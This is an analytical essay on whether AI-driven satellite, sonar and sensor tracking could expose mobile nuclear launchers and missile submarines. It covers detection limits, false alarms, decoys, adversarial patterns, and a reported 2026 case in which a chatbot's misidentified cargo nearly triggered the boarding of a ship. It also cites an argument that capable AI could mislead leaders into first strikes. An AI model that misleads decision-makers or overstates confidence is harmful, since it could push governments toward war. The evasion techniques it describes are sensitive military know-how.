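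Traffic also helps the crew. Li suggested turning at busy junctions, where the launcher briefly disappears from the radar and reappears among other vehicles. More frequent radar looks make this less effective, since a truck travelling at 20 kilometres an hour moves only 56 metres between looks ten seconds apart. Frequent looks don't help much if several similar trucks enter a long tunnel or a large depot and leave at different times. Decoys exploit the same weakness and multiply the tracks the software has to keep apart.

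Cheaper satellites with weak radars are easier to jam, because a jammer works by drowning out the radar's echoes with its own transmissions, although jamming can also reveal to the searcher where to look. But shooting satellites down becomes much less attractive when they are cheap enough to deploy by the hundreds. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a single Falcon 9 rocket can launch 60 Starlink satellites, so the owner of a large constellation could replace its losses.

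Crews can rely less on timing and more on physical cover, radar stealth and confusion. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state may not practise all its countermeasures in peacetime. The searcher would then train and test its software on launchers that were easier to follow than those it would face in a war, with little chance to correct the software before a nuclear attack. This should make an American president doubt a screen that appeared to show every launcher.

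Li worried about what each side would believe about American tracking. American leaders who thought they could track China's missiles might take risks in a crisis over Taiwan that they would otherwise avoid. Chinese leaders confident of hiding their launchers could keep moving them without warheads. But if they believed American claims of persistent tracking, whether accurate or exaggerated, they might feel forced to put warheads on missiles out on the road.

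## Recognising a launcher by machine, and how recognition fails

Even if satellites imaged every road in China, an attacker would still have to pick out the launchers from millions of other vehicles. People can't examine that many images in time, so the attacker would need software that rarely misses a launcher and almost never mistakes another vehicle for one.

The software is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron combines several numbers into one, using weights that determine how much each number counts. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the weights start out random. When the network mislabels a picture during training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly. With enough examples, the network should learn what trucks have in common and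 recognise a truck it has never seen.

A satellite image is far larger than the images a network normally processes at once, so the software cuts it into tiles and examines them separately. It gives each object it detects a position, a category and a confidence score. The operators choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more launchers but produces more false alarms, the same trade-off that Schelling's radar operators faced in telling bombers from seagulls.

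Good training pictures are scarce. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, learned from 1.28 million labelled images. *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025), a study of road traffic, uses a detector trained on 744 satellite images at 30-centimetre resolution. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one satellite image can contain many vehicles. The vehicles were labelled as 26 types, but the detector sorts them only into cars, trucks and other vehicles. That is enough for measuring traffic, but finding launchers requires telling one large truck from another, and at that resolution an 18-metre launcher is about 60 pixels long and 10 wide.

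### Why fixed sites are easier

In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri used neural networks to help analysts search for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, which are not part of China's nuclear force. They searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, a little less than 1% of the country. The search took 42 minutes on average with the software's help, compared with 60 hours by eye alone, and both methods were roughly 90% accurate. At the faster speed, searching the whole country would take about three days.

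Three days is fast enough for an air-defence site, which will still be there afterwards. The site is also much larger than a truck, and its roads and launch positions often form a recognisable pattern. Analysts can compare a doubtful site with last year's images or wait for a clearer image, and every site they confirm gives the engineers another training example. Few of these advantages apply to a mobile launcher, which could be more than a thousand kilometres away after three days. The Missouri search is therefore better evidence that software can find bases, silos and tunnel entrances than that it can find launchers on the road.

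### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

More than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar images still rely on MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s with about 14,600 images, mostly of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks identify the vehicle in these images correctly almost 99% of the time. But each vehicle stood in the centre of the picture on open grass, and most of the public images came from the same location. A network can get a high score partly by learning which patch of ground goes with which vehicle.

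Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) set harder tests in *ATRNet-STAR*. They placed 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings, including a city, a factory and woodland. They then flew a radar-carrying drone around the vehicles and collected more than 194,000 images. In the easiest test, the training and test images came from the same random mixture. In the others, they trained the models under one set of conditions and tested them under another.

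| What changed between training and testing | Most accurate of ten models | The model that did best when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angle | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| More cluttered surroundings | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 26.4% |

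The model in the last column, trained only on open ground, was right 2.7% of the time in woodland. Guessing at random among 40 types would give 2.5%.

The smaller number of training images in the harder tests explains little of the drop. The polarisation and viewing-angle tests both used 24,361 training images, yet the best score was almost twice as high in the polarisation test. Models trained on images taken at 15 degrees below the horizontal did worse as the view got steeper, and the best model was right 63% of the time at 30 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees. A satellite's viewing angle changes as it passes a road, so its software would need training images from all of those angles.

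These percentages don't apply directly to launchers. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart, several of them small cars of similar size, is harder than telling an 18-metre launcher from most of the traffic around it. But the drone flew only a few hundred metres up and resolved details of 12 to 15 centimetres, which is better than ICEYE's satellites can do, and nobody was trying to hide the vehicles.

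The best models have probably improved since then, though it is hard to say by how much. In November, *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 115 general-purpose models relevant to radar images and found that labelled radar images were still scarce. Models built specifically for radar that combine images with language did not significantly outperform similar models trained on a mixture of satellite images. Chen and colleagues also think researchers have not sufficiently tested how well the radar models distinguish similar targets or cope with new conditions. This review and the drone study both come from China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution that may have better data than it publishes.

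Photographs cause similar problems. A network trained in one region can lose accuracy in another because the roads, vehicles, light and camera angle differ. Fang, Jeon and colleagues used generative AI to produce labelled aerial images for additional training (*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, 2025). This improved a standard measure of detection accuracy by 4% to 23% over training only on labelled images from the original region. The same approach could produce images of launchers in settings where nobody has photographed them, such as in snow or beside a forest.

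Real military examples may still be necessary. Models trained on civilian data may do poorly on military vehicles, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), which uses a new European military dataset to examine whether ready-made models have removed the need for military data. An intelligence agency has an advantage over academic researchers because it can collect its own images of foreign launchers on parade and on exercise, but it can't collect images of any disguises that crews are saving for a war.

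### Right 25% of the time, claiming 90%

The US Air Force ran into the problem of viewing angles in an experiment. According to Fetter and Sankaran, engineers trained a target recognition program to find one surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant, and it performed well under those conditions. When the testers switched to a sensor that was tracking several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%.

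A network's score can look like a probability without being one. Many networks convert their results into percentages that add up to 100% across the categories they were trained on. The network must then assign even an unfamiliar object to one of those categories, sometimes with a very high score. Engineers can correct the scores by checking them against test images. If objects with a score of 90% turn out to be launchers only 70% of the time, the software can report 70% instead. But the correction is reliable only while new images resemble the test images, and a launcher crew in wartime would try to make them differ.

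Overstated confidence could mislead a leader. Suppose an opponent has 20 launchers, and the software reports a position for each with 90% confidence. The leader would expect an attack to hit 18 launchers and leave two. If only 25% of the positions were correct, the attack would hit five and leave 15. An accurate confidence score of 25% would be safer, because few leaders would start a nuclear war on that basis.

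### A hundred false targets for each launcher

Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms, because ordinary vehicles far outnumber launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100 million other vehicles and the software examines them all. If it mistakes 0.01% of the other vehicles for launchers, it produces 10,000 false alarms. If it also recognises 90% of the launchers, only 90 of its 10,090 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

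People could check the alarms, but at one minute per image, 167 analysts would need an hour to review 10,000 false targets, and a launcher can drive 40 kilometres in that time.

Knowing where to look can help as much as better software. If the attacker knows that the launchers are in an area with only a million other vehicles, the same software produces 100 false targets, or one for each launcher. Israel and the United States had this advantage over Iran because they already knew where many of its bases were. However, the search would miss any launcher that had left the area.

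Engineers also divide the work into stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993 for radar images. The software first discards areas that obviously contain no target, then examines the rest more closely to remove false alarms, and finally classifies what is left. This saves a great deal of computing, but if one stage discards a launcher, later stages can't recover it. If each stage keeps 95% of the launchers that reach it, about 86% get through all three.

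Looking at each target again is another way to cut false alarms. The table continues the example above under two assumptions about what causes the false alarms. In the third column, every error is independent. In the fourth, 1,000 of the 10,000 false targets are vehicles that resemble launchers, such as trucks carrying long tanks, and the software misidentifies them every time.

| When the software reports a launcher | Launchers found, out of 100 | False targets if all errors are independent | False targets if 1,000 vehicles always fool it |
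|---|---|---|---|
| After one look | 90 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| If both of two looks raise an alarm | 81 | 1 | About 1,000 |
| If all three of three looks raise an alarm | 73 | Almost none | About 1,000 |
| If either of two looks raises an alarm | 99 | About 20,000 | About 19,000 |

If errors are independent, a second look removes nearly all the false targets, but the attacker also loses nine of the launchers it had found, because the software has to recognise each one twice. With the more permissive rule in the last row, the attacker finds 99 launchers on average, but the list also includes about 20,000 other vehicles. A disarming strike needs a list that is both complete and short, and neither rule produces one. All the rules also assume that the searcher can find the same truck again for the second look, which is difficult in traffic.

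Further looks don't help when errors share a cause. The truck with the long tank will still resemble a launcher tomorrow, so about 1,000 false targets remain however often the satellites return. Sending one warhead at each would use more than half of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed, and a moving target usually needs several. Both looks may also miss a launcher because it is under trees, so the 99 in the last row is probably too high.

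A second kind of sensor helps if its mistakes differ from those of the first. A photograph might show that a long object is a water tank, and a search for military radio signals would rule out most civilian trucks. If the second sensor wrongly accepted only 1% of the false targets and kept 80% of the launchers, it would reduce 10,000 false targets to 100 and 90 launchers to 72. Most of the remaining false targets would be objects that look like launchers to both sensors, such as decoys with transmitters or ordinary army trucks.

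Combining sources can also make a system too confident. Starting from even odds, two independent reports that each justify 90% confidence would together justify about 99%. If the second report only repeats the mistake in the first, it justifies no increase. Software that treats the two as independent would still show 99%.

### Decoys, disguises and adversarial patterns

Decoys are especially useful to a small force because they make it look like a large one. If a state with 20 launchers builds 180 decoys that no sensor can distinguish from real launchers, the attacker must find and strike 200 objects. Stronger models would probably expose cheap decoys. An inflatable launcher may look right in a photograph but return the wrong radar echo, leave no tyre tracks or never move. A model that combined such clues over several weeks could reject decoys that would fool a person looking at a single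 photograph.

The state could respond by giving its decoys engines, metal parts and crews, but they would then cost much more. Iraq's decoys in 1991 only had to fool aircrews who saw them briefly. To fool a system that watches for weeks, the state would need something close to a second fleet of trucks, with drivers who follow the same routines as the real crews.

A crew can also use nets, false panels or a different cab to make the launcher look unlike the software's training examples. The drone tests suggest that many models would perform badly on such images. Stronger models would probably help most against this kind of disguise, because a person can often recognise a car under a sheet, so the picture must still contain enough information. Engineers could also generate training images of launchers under many kinds of cover, but they might not anticipate one that the other side was holding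 back for a war.

Adversarial patterns exploit the way a network calculates its answer. Fetter and Sankaran explain that very small changes to a picture, which a person may not notice, can make a network misclassify it. Someone with a copy of the network can calculate which changes will mislead it most. Many demonstrations use computer-generated pictures, but researchers have also altered physical stop signs in ways designed to fool self-driving cars.

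Such a pattern would be harder to use on a launcher. A satellite with 30-centimetre pixels blurs finer details, and the pattern has to work in changing light and from different angles. Ordinary paint also has little effect on a radar echo. The owner is unlikely to have a copy of the attacker's software. A pattern designed for one network sometimes fools another, but the owner couldn't test whether it would, and a software update might make it useless. A strangely painted truck might also attract a human analyst's attention.

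A small state would therefore be unwise to rely on adversarial patterns alone. The patterns may still worry an attacker, who can't prove that its software has no blind spots. Fetter and Sankaran note that neural networks outperform humans on many benchmarks but often fail in practice, though many observers expect these failures to disappear with experience. But to launch a disarming strike, the attacker would have to be confident that the remaining failures wouldn't all occur on the same day.

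The Soviet plan for a missile carrier that looked like a common semi-trailer truck is different, because better image recognition wouldn't defeat it. If the carrier and an ordinary truck produce the same image, even a perfect model can't tell them apart from the image alone. Identifying the carrier would require other evidence, such as where the truck is parked overnight, which depots it visits and whether the same vehicles always follow it. Bracken expects AI to find patterns of this kind.

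To defeat that search, the Soviet crews would have had to behave like freight drivers as well as look like them. That is difficult with a nuclear missile on board, because the guards, escorts and special depots that protect the warhead against theft and accidents also make the truck easier to recognise. A state that removed them to improve the disguise would run a greater risk of losing control of a weapon.

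### The false report about a Chinese ship

A false find can be dangerous even if no launcher is involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes an incident from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the American military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

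Their story appeared on CNN, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the error arose. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

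CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. Its account relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the intelligence report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That is one person's judgement, and boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. But the preparations to board show that a false report could be acted on before anyone checked it.

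The chatbot's mistake was different from the kind a recognition program makes. The ship was real and the military knew where it was, but the chatbot was wrong about what was inside. A system tracking launchers might make a similar error by reporting that ordinary missiles had nuclear warheads, or that a supply convoy was carrying warheads out of storage. Better images wouldn't necessarily correct either error.

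Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot was working under direct human supervision. The analyst's involvement didn't prevent the error, and the report's familiar format apparently made it look more reliable to everyone who read it later. The operation stopped because other people went back to the original evidence. Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying information produced by AI, so this check may depend on who happens to receive the report.

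A confident error could persuade a government that it had found nearly all of an opponent's weapons and could safely attack them. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that AI could encourage first strikes by making leaders overconfident in this way. He adds that more capable systems may make fewer routine errors but be better at misleading people. Officials who had seen a system succeed a hundred times might not check it carefully the next time.

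An error could also persuade a government that an attack was coming. The government in the earlier example would fire first if it put the chance of attack above 60%. A false report that raised its estimate from 20% to 70% would be enough, even if the software had not located a single launcher. Unlike an aircraft on its way to a ship, a ballistic missile can't turn back. South Korea's 30-minute Kill Chain would leave very little time to recheck the original evidence.

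## Missile submarines: Soviet boats in the Cold War and small fleets today

In the late 1960s and 1970s, the US Navy followed many Soviet missile submarines through the Atlantic, sometimes for an entire patrol. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through a narrow stretch of sea. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014) uses this history to argue that mobile weapons have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe. Most analysts consider missile submarines the safest nuclear weapons, because satellites lose sight of them once they dive. Britain, France, China and India each have only a few missile submarines today, and the safety of these submarines depends largely on whether they can stay quiet and avoid narrow passages.

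### Listening for Soviet boats

Early Soviet submarine missiles couldn't reach the United States from Soviet waters. Most of the boats were based in the western Soviet Union, so they had to enter the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could concentrate its search.

The US Navy listened with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones on the seabed. Sound slows down as water gets colder and speeds up as pressure rises. Cooling has more effect near the surface and pressure has more effect deeper down, so sound travels slowest at a depth in between. Sound bends towards that depth from above and below, and noise trapped there can travel a very long way. SOSUS could detect submarines hundreds of miles away.

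SOSUS gave only a rough position for a Soviet boat, so the Navy sent patrol aircraft and attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, to find it. An attack submarine would intercept the boat as it came through the gap and follow it by its noise. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were following.

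Intercepted Soviet communications also helped, though most of the details remain secret. The United States reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables and learned about patrol schedules, crew tactics and maintenance problems. Intelligence centres combined all this into a daily report on each submarine's location. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

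An admiral is not a neutral source on his own service's success, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. The Soviet Union also had well over a thousand missiles in silos, while Britain would have no nuclear weapons left if it lost its submarines.

### How the boats became harder to follow

In the 1970s the Soviet Navy introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from near the Soviet coast. The boats no longer had to pass the American barriers, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. Analysts call such protected home waters "bastions". These waters were too shallow for the deep layer that carried sound to SOSUS, so even a fairly loud Delta was hard to hear from far away.

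The US Navy adapted with ships that towed long lines of hydrophones and with sensors it could lay at short notice. Its submarines could still follow a Delta if they picked it up as it left port. Jeremiah's remark dates from this later period, so the move to home waters made tracking more dangerous but did not end it.

Quieter submarines did more lasting damage to the American advantage. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its former lead in sonar and quietness. An American general said in 2021 that a new class of Russian attack submarine was nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines for pursuit, with about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

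### What AI can do with faint sounds

Hydrophones record the sounds of waves, ships and animals, and perhaps a faint tone from a submarine's machinery. A neural network trained on labelled recordings can learn to pick out such tones, including some that an operator would miss.

If software could detect a sound half as strong as before, the same hydrophones could pick up a boat about 40% farther away where sound spreads in every direction, and up to twice as far away where the surface and seabed confine it. This gain is useful, but halving the submarine's noise would cancel it. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, would improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly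 unlikely in the coming decades.

False alarms limit sonar, as they do the search for launchers. According to Stefanick, software searching a large area makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour. At a million decisions an hour, even an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce 240 false alarms a day, and a ship or aircraft might have to check each one.

AI could also combine data from many weak sensors. If each sensor checks its own recordings for a submarine, it needs to send only a short message. If all the sensors send their raw recordings, software can add up traces too faint for any single sensor to detect. The second method detects quieter boats but requires sending far more data, and underwater links carry very little. Stefanick also cites theoretical work showing that too many false alarms can make tracking software fail, even with unlimited computing power.

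AI may be at least as useful for the work that Cold War intelligence centres did. Software could compare years of port images, repair schedules and intercepted messages to predict when a boat will leave. The crew of an attack submarine would then know when to wait outside the port. Bracken proposes a similar method for missile launchers.

The US Navy has already tested SensorMAX, an AI-powered sonar system from Lockheed Martin, at a multinational Pacific exercise in summer 2026, as Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*. Singsit (2026), in *Lockheed Martin, US Navy test AI-powered SensorMAX sonar at RIMPAC 26*, describes the system as retrainable, which matters because repairs and new equipment change how a submarine sounds. A navy can record its own and its allies' submarines whenever it likes, but it may have few recordings of the quietest foreign boats to train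 on, because those boats are hard to detect.

Simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming will shorten the range at which sonar can detect submarines in most of the areas studied.

### Magnetism, waves and laser light

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have used this to find submarines since the Second World War. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect the same boat from ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ordinary magnetometer can detect a missile submarine with a low magnetic field from a few hundred metres. A superconducting quantum sensor might have a range of a few kilometres, and a sensor at the theoretical limit might reach about 10 kilometres. Natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are much larger than these signals, so real ranges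 could be shorter.

American missile submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. A drone aircraft flying at 120 kilometres an hour with a sensor range of 5 kilometres sweeps a strip 10 kilometres wide and covers 28,800 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 such aircraft, flying continuously. The table extends Fetter and Sankaran's calculation to other sensors and to a notional patrol area of 1 million square kilometres.

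| Range of the sensor | Aircraft needed for 300 million sq km | Aircraft needed for 1 million sq km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km (ordinary magnetometer) | 170,000 | 580 |
| 3 km (superconducting sensor) | 17,000 | 58 |
| 5 km (the example above) | 10,000 | 35 |
| 10 km (theoretical limit) | 5,000 | 17 |

A submarine confined to a small area is much easier to search for, provided its owner can't shoot down the aircraft looking for it. Even then, a daily scan isn't enough to track the submarine, because at 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour) it can move more than 200 kilometres between scans.

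Submarines are easier still to find in a narrow passage. Continuously watching the 300 million square kilometres of ocean would take nearly 4 million floating sensors with a range of 5 kilometres, but 25 of them could cover a strait 250 kilometres wide. Fetter and Sankaran think quantum magnetometers could help detect boats there that are too quiet to hear. The submarine's owner could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys in response. Decoys wouldn't easily fool a gravity sensor, but it could detect a missile submarine from about 300 metres away at best.

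Radar satellites cannot detect any wave from a slow submarine at a depth of 100 metres, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, so better software would have no signal to analyse. A submarine also leaves a wake of turbulence and small temperature changes, which can spread upwards. In the 1970s, American and Soviet scientists began studying whether radar could detect these wakes. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar detection works reliably against slow, deep submarines, though it might work against an attack submarine moving fast in shallow water.

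Lasers can detect objects a short way below the surface of the sea. Stefanick estimates that a satellite passing over a submarine would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit it three times. At one joule per pulse, searching a single narrow line would require a 2-kilowatt laser. Cloud would block the light, and any object about 10 metres across could cause a false alarm.

### Following a boat once found

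A submarine can move into water that the searcher has just checked. If one complete sweep of the area takes time T, and the boat moves at random, the chance of having found it after time t is roughly

1 − e^(−t/T)

One sweep finds the submarine 63% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes three sweeps, and a 99% chance takes more than four and a half. These figures are for a perfect sensor and a crew that doesn't try to evade it.

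The searcher then has to keep up with the boat. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the searcher has to manoeuvre to work out where the boat is. It therefore needs to be faster than the boat and quiet enough to go unnoticed.

Uncrewed underwater vehicles could provide more pursuers, and AI could let them avoid reefs and fishing nets or react when a submarine turns, without contacting an operator. Energy is the harder problem. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large underwater drone with an improved power source, which could travel 2,780 kilometres at 5 knots. It would run for about 12 days, while a missile submarine can stay out for months. At 10 knots the drone would last about 30 hours, so a submarine could outlast it by speeding up for a day or two, though it would make more noise.

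Several drones could work in relay, but each replacement would have to be close to wherever the submarine was. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick thinks the quieting needed to keep such a drone hidden would make it almost as expensive as an attack submarine.

The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more pessimistic, and suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms that find and stalk missile submarines. It accepts that sending data from deep water in real time is still a distant prospect. Progress on large drones has also been slow. According to O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, the US Navy's Orca is about five years late, and developers expect the Manta Ray, another American design, to be operational in about a decade.

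### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

As early as 2015, Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reported a forecast by Bryan Clark, a former American submariner, that low-frequency sonar, flashing lights and greater computing power would make submarines much easier to detect. Clark has since written that seabed sensors are spreading around chokepoints, but that new sonar alone won't make the oceans transparent. American submarines are still the quietest, and their crews can make them harder for active sonar to detect.

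*Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes a study led by Roger Bradbury at the Australian National University that looked 30 years ahead. The study concluded that the oceans would become broadly transparent and that new ways of hiding would help less than they had in the past. The second conclusion matters most because quieter submarines have so far offset most of the improvements in listening.

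David Stupples, writing for City St George's, University of London, in 2025, expected the oceans to become transparent in the 2030s. He predicted that AI would combine data from many kinds of sensor to forecast where submarines were going, much as meteorology moved from observing the weather to forecasting it. But weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, while a navy rarely learns where a foreign missile submarine was, so it would have far fewer chances to correct its software.

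China is building the most ambitious network of this kind. Graham and Singer, in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. Salisbury CND's *Undersea sensor net to turn the ocean transparent* explains that devices near the surface would convert slow underwater sound messages into fast satellite transmissions, and seabed stations would recharge drones. DW reports that one Chinese team wants its detection network to learn on its own to keep up with new evasion tactics.

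Chinese articles have suggested that such a system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, attach significant caveats to this figure. The figure is a projection, and no navy has tried to evade the finished system.

Stefanick agrees that sensors will improve but expects them to help the side hiding submarines more than the side hunting them. A state can lay cables, recharge drones and use active sonar much more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. He therefore expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Under his argument, some patches of water could be fairly transparent, but foreign attack submarines there would be in more danger than the missile submarines they were hunting. Cote (2019), in *Invisible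 nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans*, similarly argues that whether missile submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

### Britain and France: one boat on patrol

Britain and France have four missile submarines each and normally keep about one at sea. The others are under repair, in training or preparing to leave, and a surprise attack could destroy them in port.

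If Britain had one missile submarine at sea and an enemy had a 10% chance of following any given boat, the enemy would have a 10% chance of following the whole British force at sea. With two boats at sea, that chance would fall to 1%, if the chances of following each were independent. Sending out a second boat would thus protect Britain as much as making the first one ten times less likely to be followed.

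A larger fleet does little to slow the search. By the formula above, three sweeps give a 95% chance of finding one boat, and a little over five give the same chance of finding all ten boats in a fleet of ten. But the enemy then needs ten pursuers, all of which have to keep contact until the attack, whereas against Britain or France it may need only one.

Open water is the main protection for British and French missile submarines. British boats carry the same type of missile as American ones, which gives them a similarly vast area to hide in, and French missiles also have a very long range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick cites this as evidence of how hard modern submarines are to detect, even for each other. But such an accident could also force a country's only patrolling boat to go home.

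Missile submarines are most vulnerable at the start of a patrol, when an enemy could wait for them outside port, as American submarines did. Each country's four boats belong to a single class, so a sound that gave one away might give away all of them. Cazalet (2026) reports that navies in the North Atlantic are spreading crewed and uncrewed sensors more widely, though the article, *Thales details evolving uncrewed ASW technologies*, is mainly about one manufacturer's products. The sensors are meant for hunting Russian submarines, and could reveal one waiting for a British or French boat.

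### China and India: staying close to home

China has about six missile submarines, which have to pass between islands belonging to American allies and partners to reach the open Pacific. Stefanick reports that Chinese researchers have published estimates of how far away American and Japanese sensors could hear a submarine in one such passage. It is unclear how loud the Chinese boats are. US naval intelligence rated them noisier than older Russian attack submarines in 2009, but a retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States couldn't be confident of finding them once a crisis began.

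China therefore keeps its boats near home, as the Soviet Union did with the Deltas, and newer, longer-range missiles make this easier. The patrol area is much smaller than the open ocean, but Chinese forces also hunt the American submarines that search it. Suppose an American submarine would take an average of 30 days to find a Chinese missile submarine, and Chinese sensors would take an average of ten to find the American one. If both searches are random, the Chinese side succeeds first 75% of the time. Doubling the number of Chinese sensors would raise this to about 86%.

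Following a boat in these waters is also dangerous, because the Chinese captain can lead the pursuer past sensors on the seabed. Underwater drones may not be much safer, because China could try to detect them with equipment like that tested at a US Navy exercise. In August, TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines* described the test, which combined a listening array with a buoy that sends out pulses of sound.

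India has only a few missile submarines, and the first entered service with missiles that flew less than 1,000 kilometres. Indian boats can sail directly into the open ocean, but with such missiles they would have to come close to their targets, and much of China would be out of range unless they passed through narrow straits into waters that China watches closely. Longer-range missiles would let them stay nearer home. India would then need aircraft, ships and sensors to keep its home waters safe, and it might also need these elsewhere in a war.

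Keeping missile submarines in protected waters also puts them in the middle of a conventional war. American forces would want to sink Chinese attack submarines, which may be in the same area as the missile submarines. Sonar software could make it easier to tell the two apart, but it could also misidentify one with high confidence. An American captain who thought he was sinking an attack submarine could destroy a sixth of China's missile submarines, and Beijing might take it for the start of a disarming strike.

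## Cyber operations against nuclear command and launch systems

Even a missile submarine that nobody can find can't retaliate if it never receives the order to fire. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications a government uses to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An attacker that broke into this system might prevent a state from retaliating, at least temporarily, without destroying any missiles. There is no public evidence that any government has done this to a nuclear-armed opponent, although secrecy would hide any success or failure.

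### Spying, interference and false warning

Stolen information can help an attacker find the weapons. A repair schedule or a fuel order may show where a launcher will be next week, even if no satellite photographs it. Bracken counts hacked computers among the sources that AI could combine to locate launchers. A single theft from a headquarters could expose every launcher at once. But the information becomes outdated when crews change their plans, and an owner who discovers the theft can leave false plans for the thief to find.

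Interference with an order or a launch makes weapons unusable while it lasts but doesn't destroy them. It could make a conventional or nuclear strike much more effective. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 36% chance of destroying all 20 launchers. If it also had an even chance of cutting off every surviving crew until it could find them, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise to about 68%. Standing orders would defeat this plan. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government, so cutting off a submarine's communications wouldn't necessarily stop it from firing.

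False warning data matters most to a state that relies on launch on warning. If an attacker could hide its missiles from that state's warning system, the state's own missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads arrived. Showing missiles that don't exist could start a war. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found nothing. To pass that check, an intruder would have had to falsify the satellite and radar data in the same way. A small state with no warning satellites has less data for an intruder to corrupt, but fewer ways to check a suspicious report.

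AI could make such checks faster. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that it could spot unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a faulty or unreliable sensor. That should help with accidents, which have caused several nuclear false alarms. It may help less against an intruder who makes the false readings look normal.

### North Korea's failed missile tests

The best-known report of interference is a March 2017 New York Times article on North Korea. It reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme, in the hope of spoiling test launches. The Musudan missile failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. The article also reported doubts that sabotage was responsible, because manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence can also make missiles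 fail.

The failure rate can't show whether the missiles were sabotaged. If a missile normally worked half the time, the chance of at least seven failures in eight launches would be only about 4%, so sabotage would look likely. But the chance would be about 50% if the missile normally worked one time in five, and a new design rushed into testing could easily be that unreliable. In 2017 North Korea successfully flew three new types of missile, two of them with intercontinental range. The United States may have lost its access or chosen not to use it, or it may never have caused the earlier failures. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* treats the campaign as a proven success but gives no evidence.

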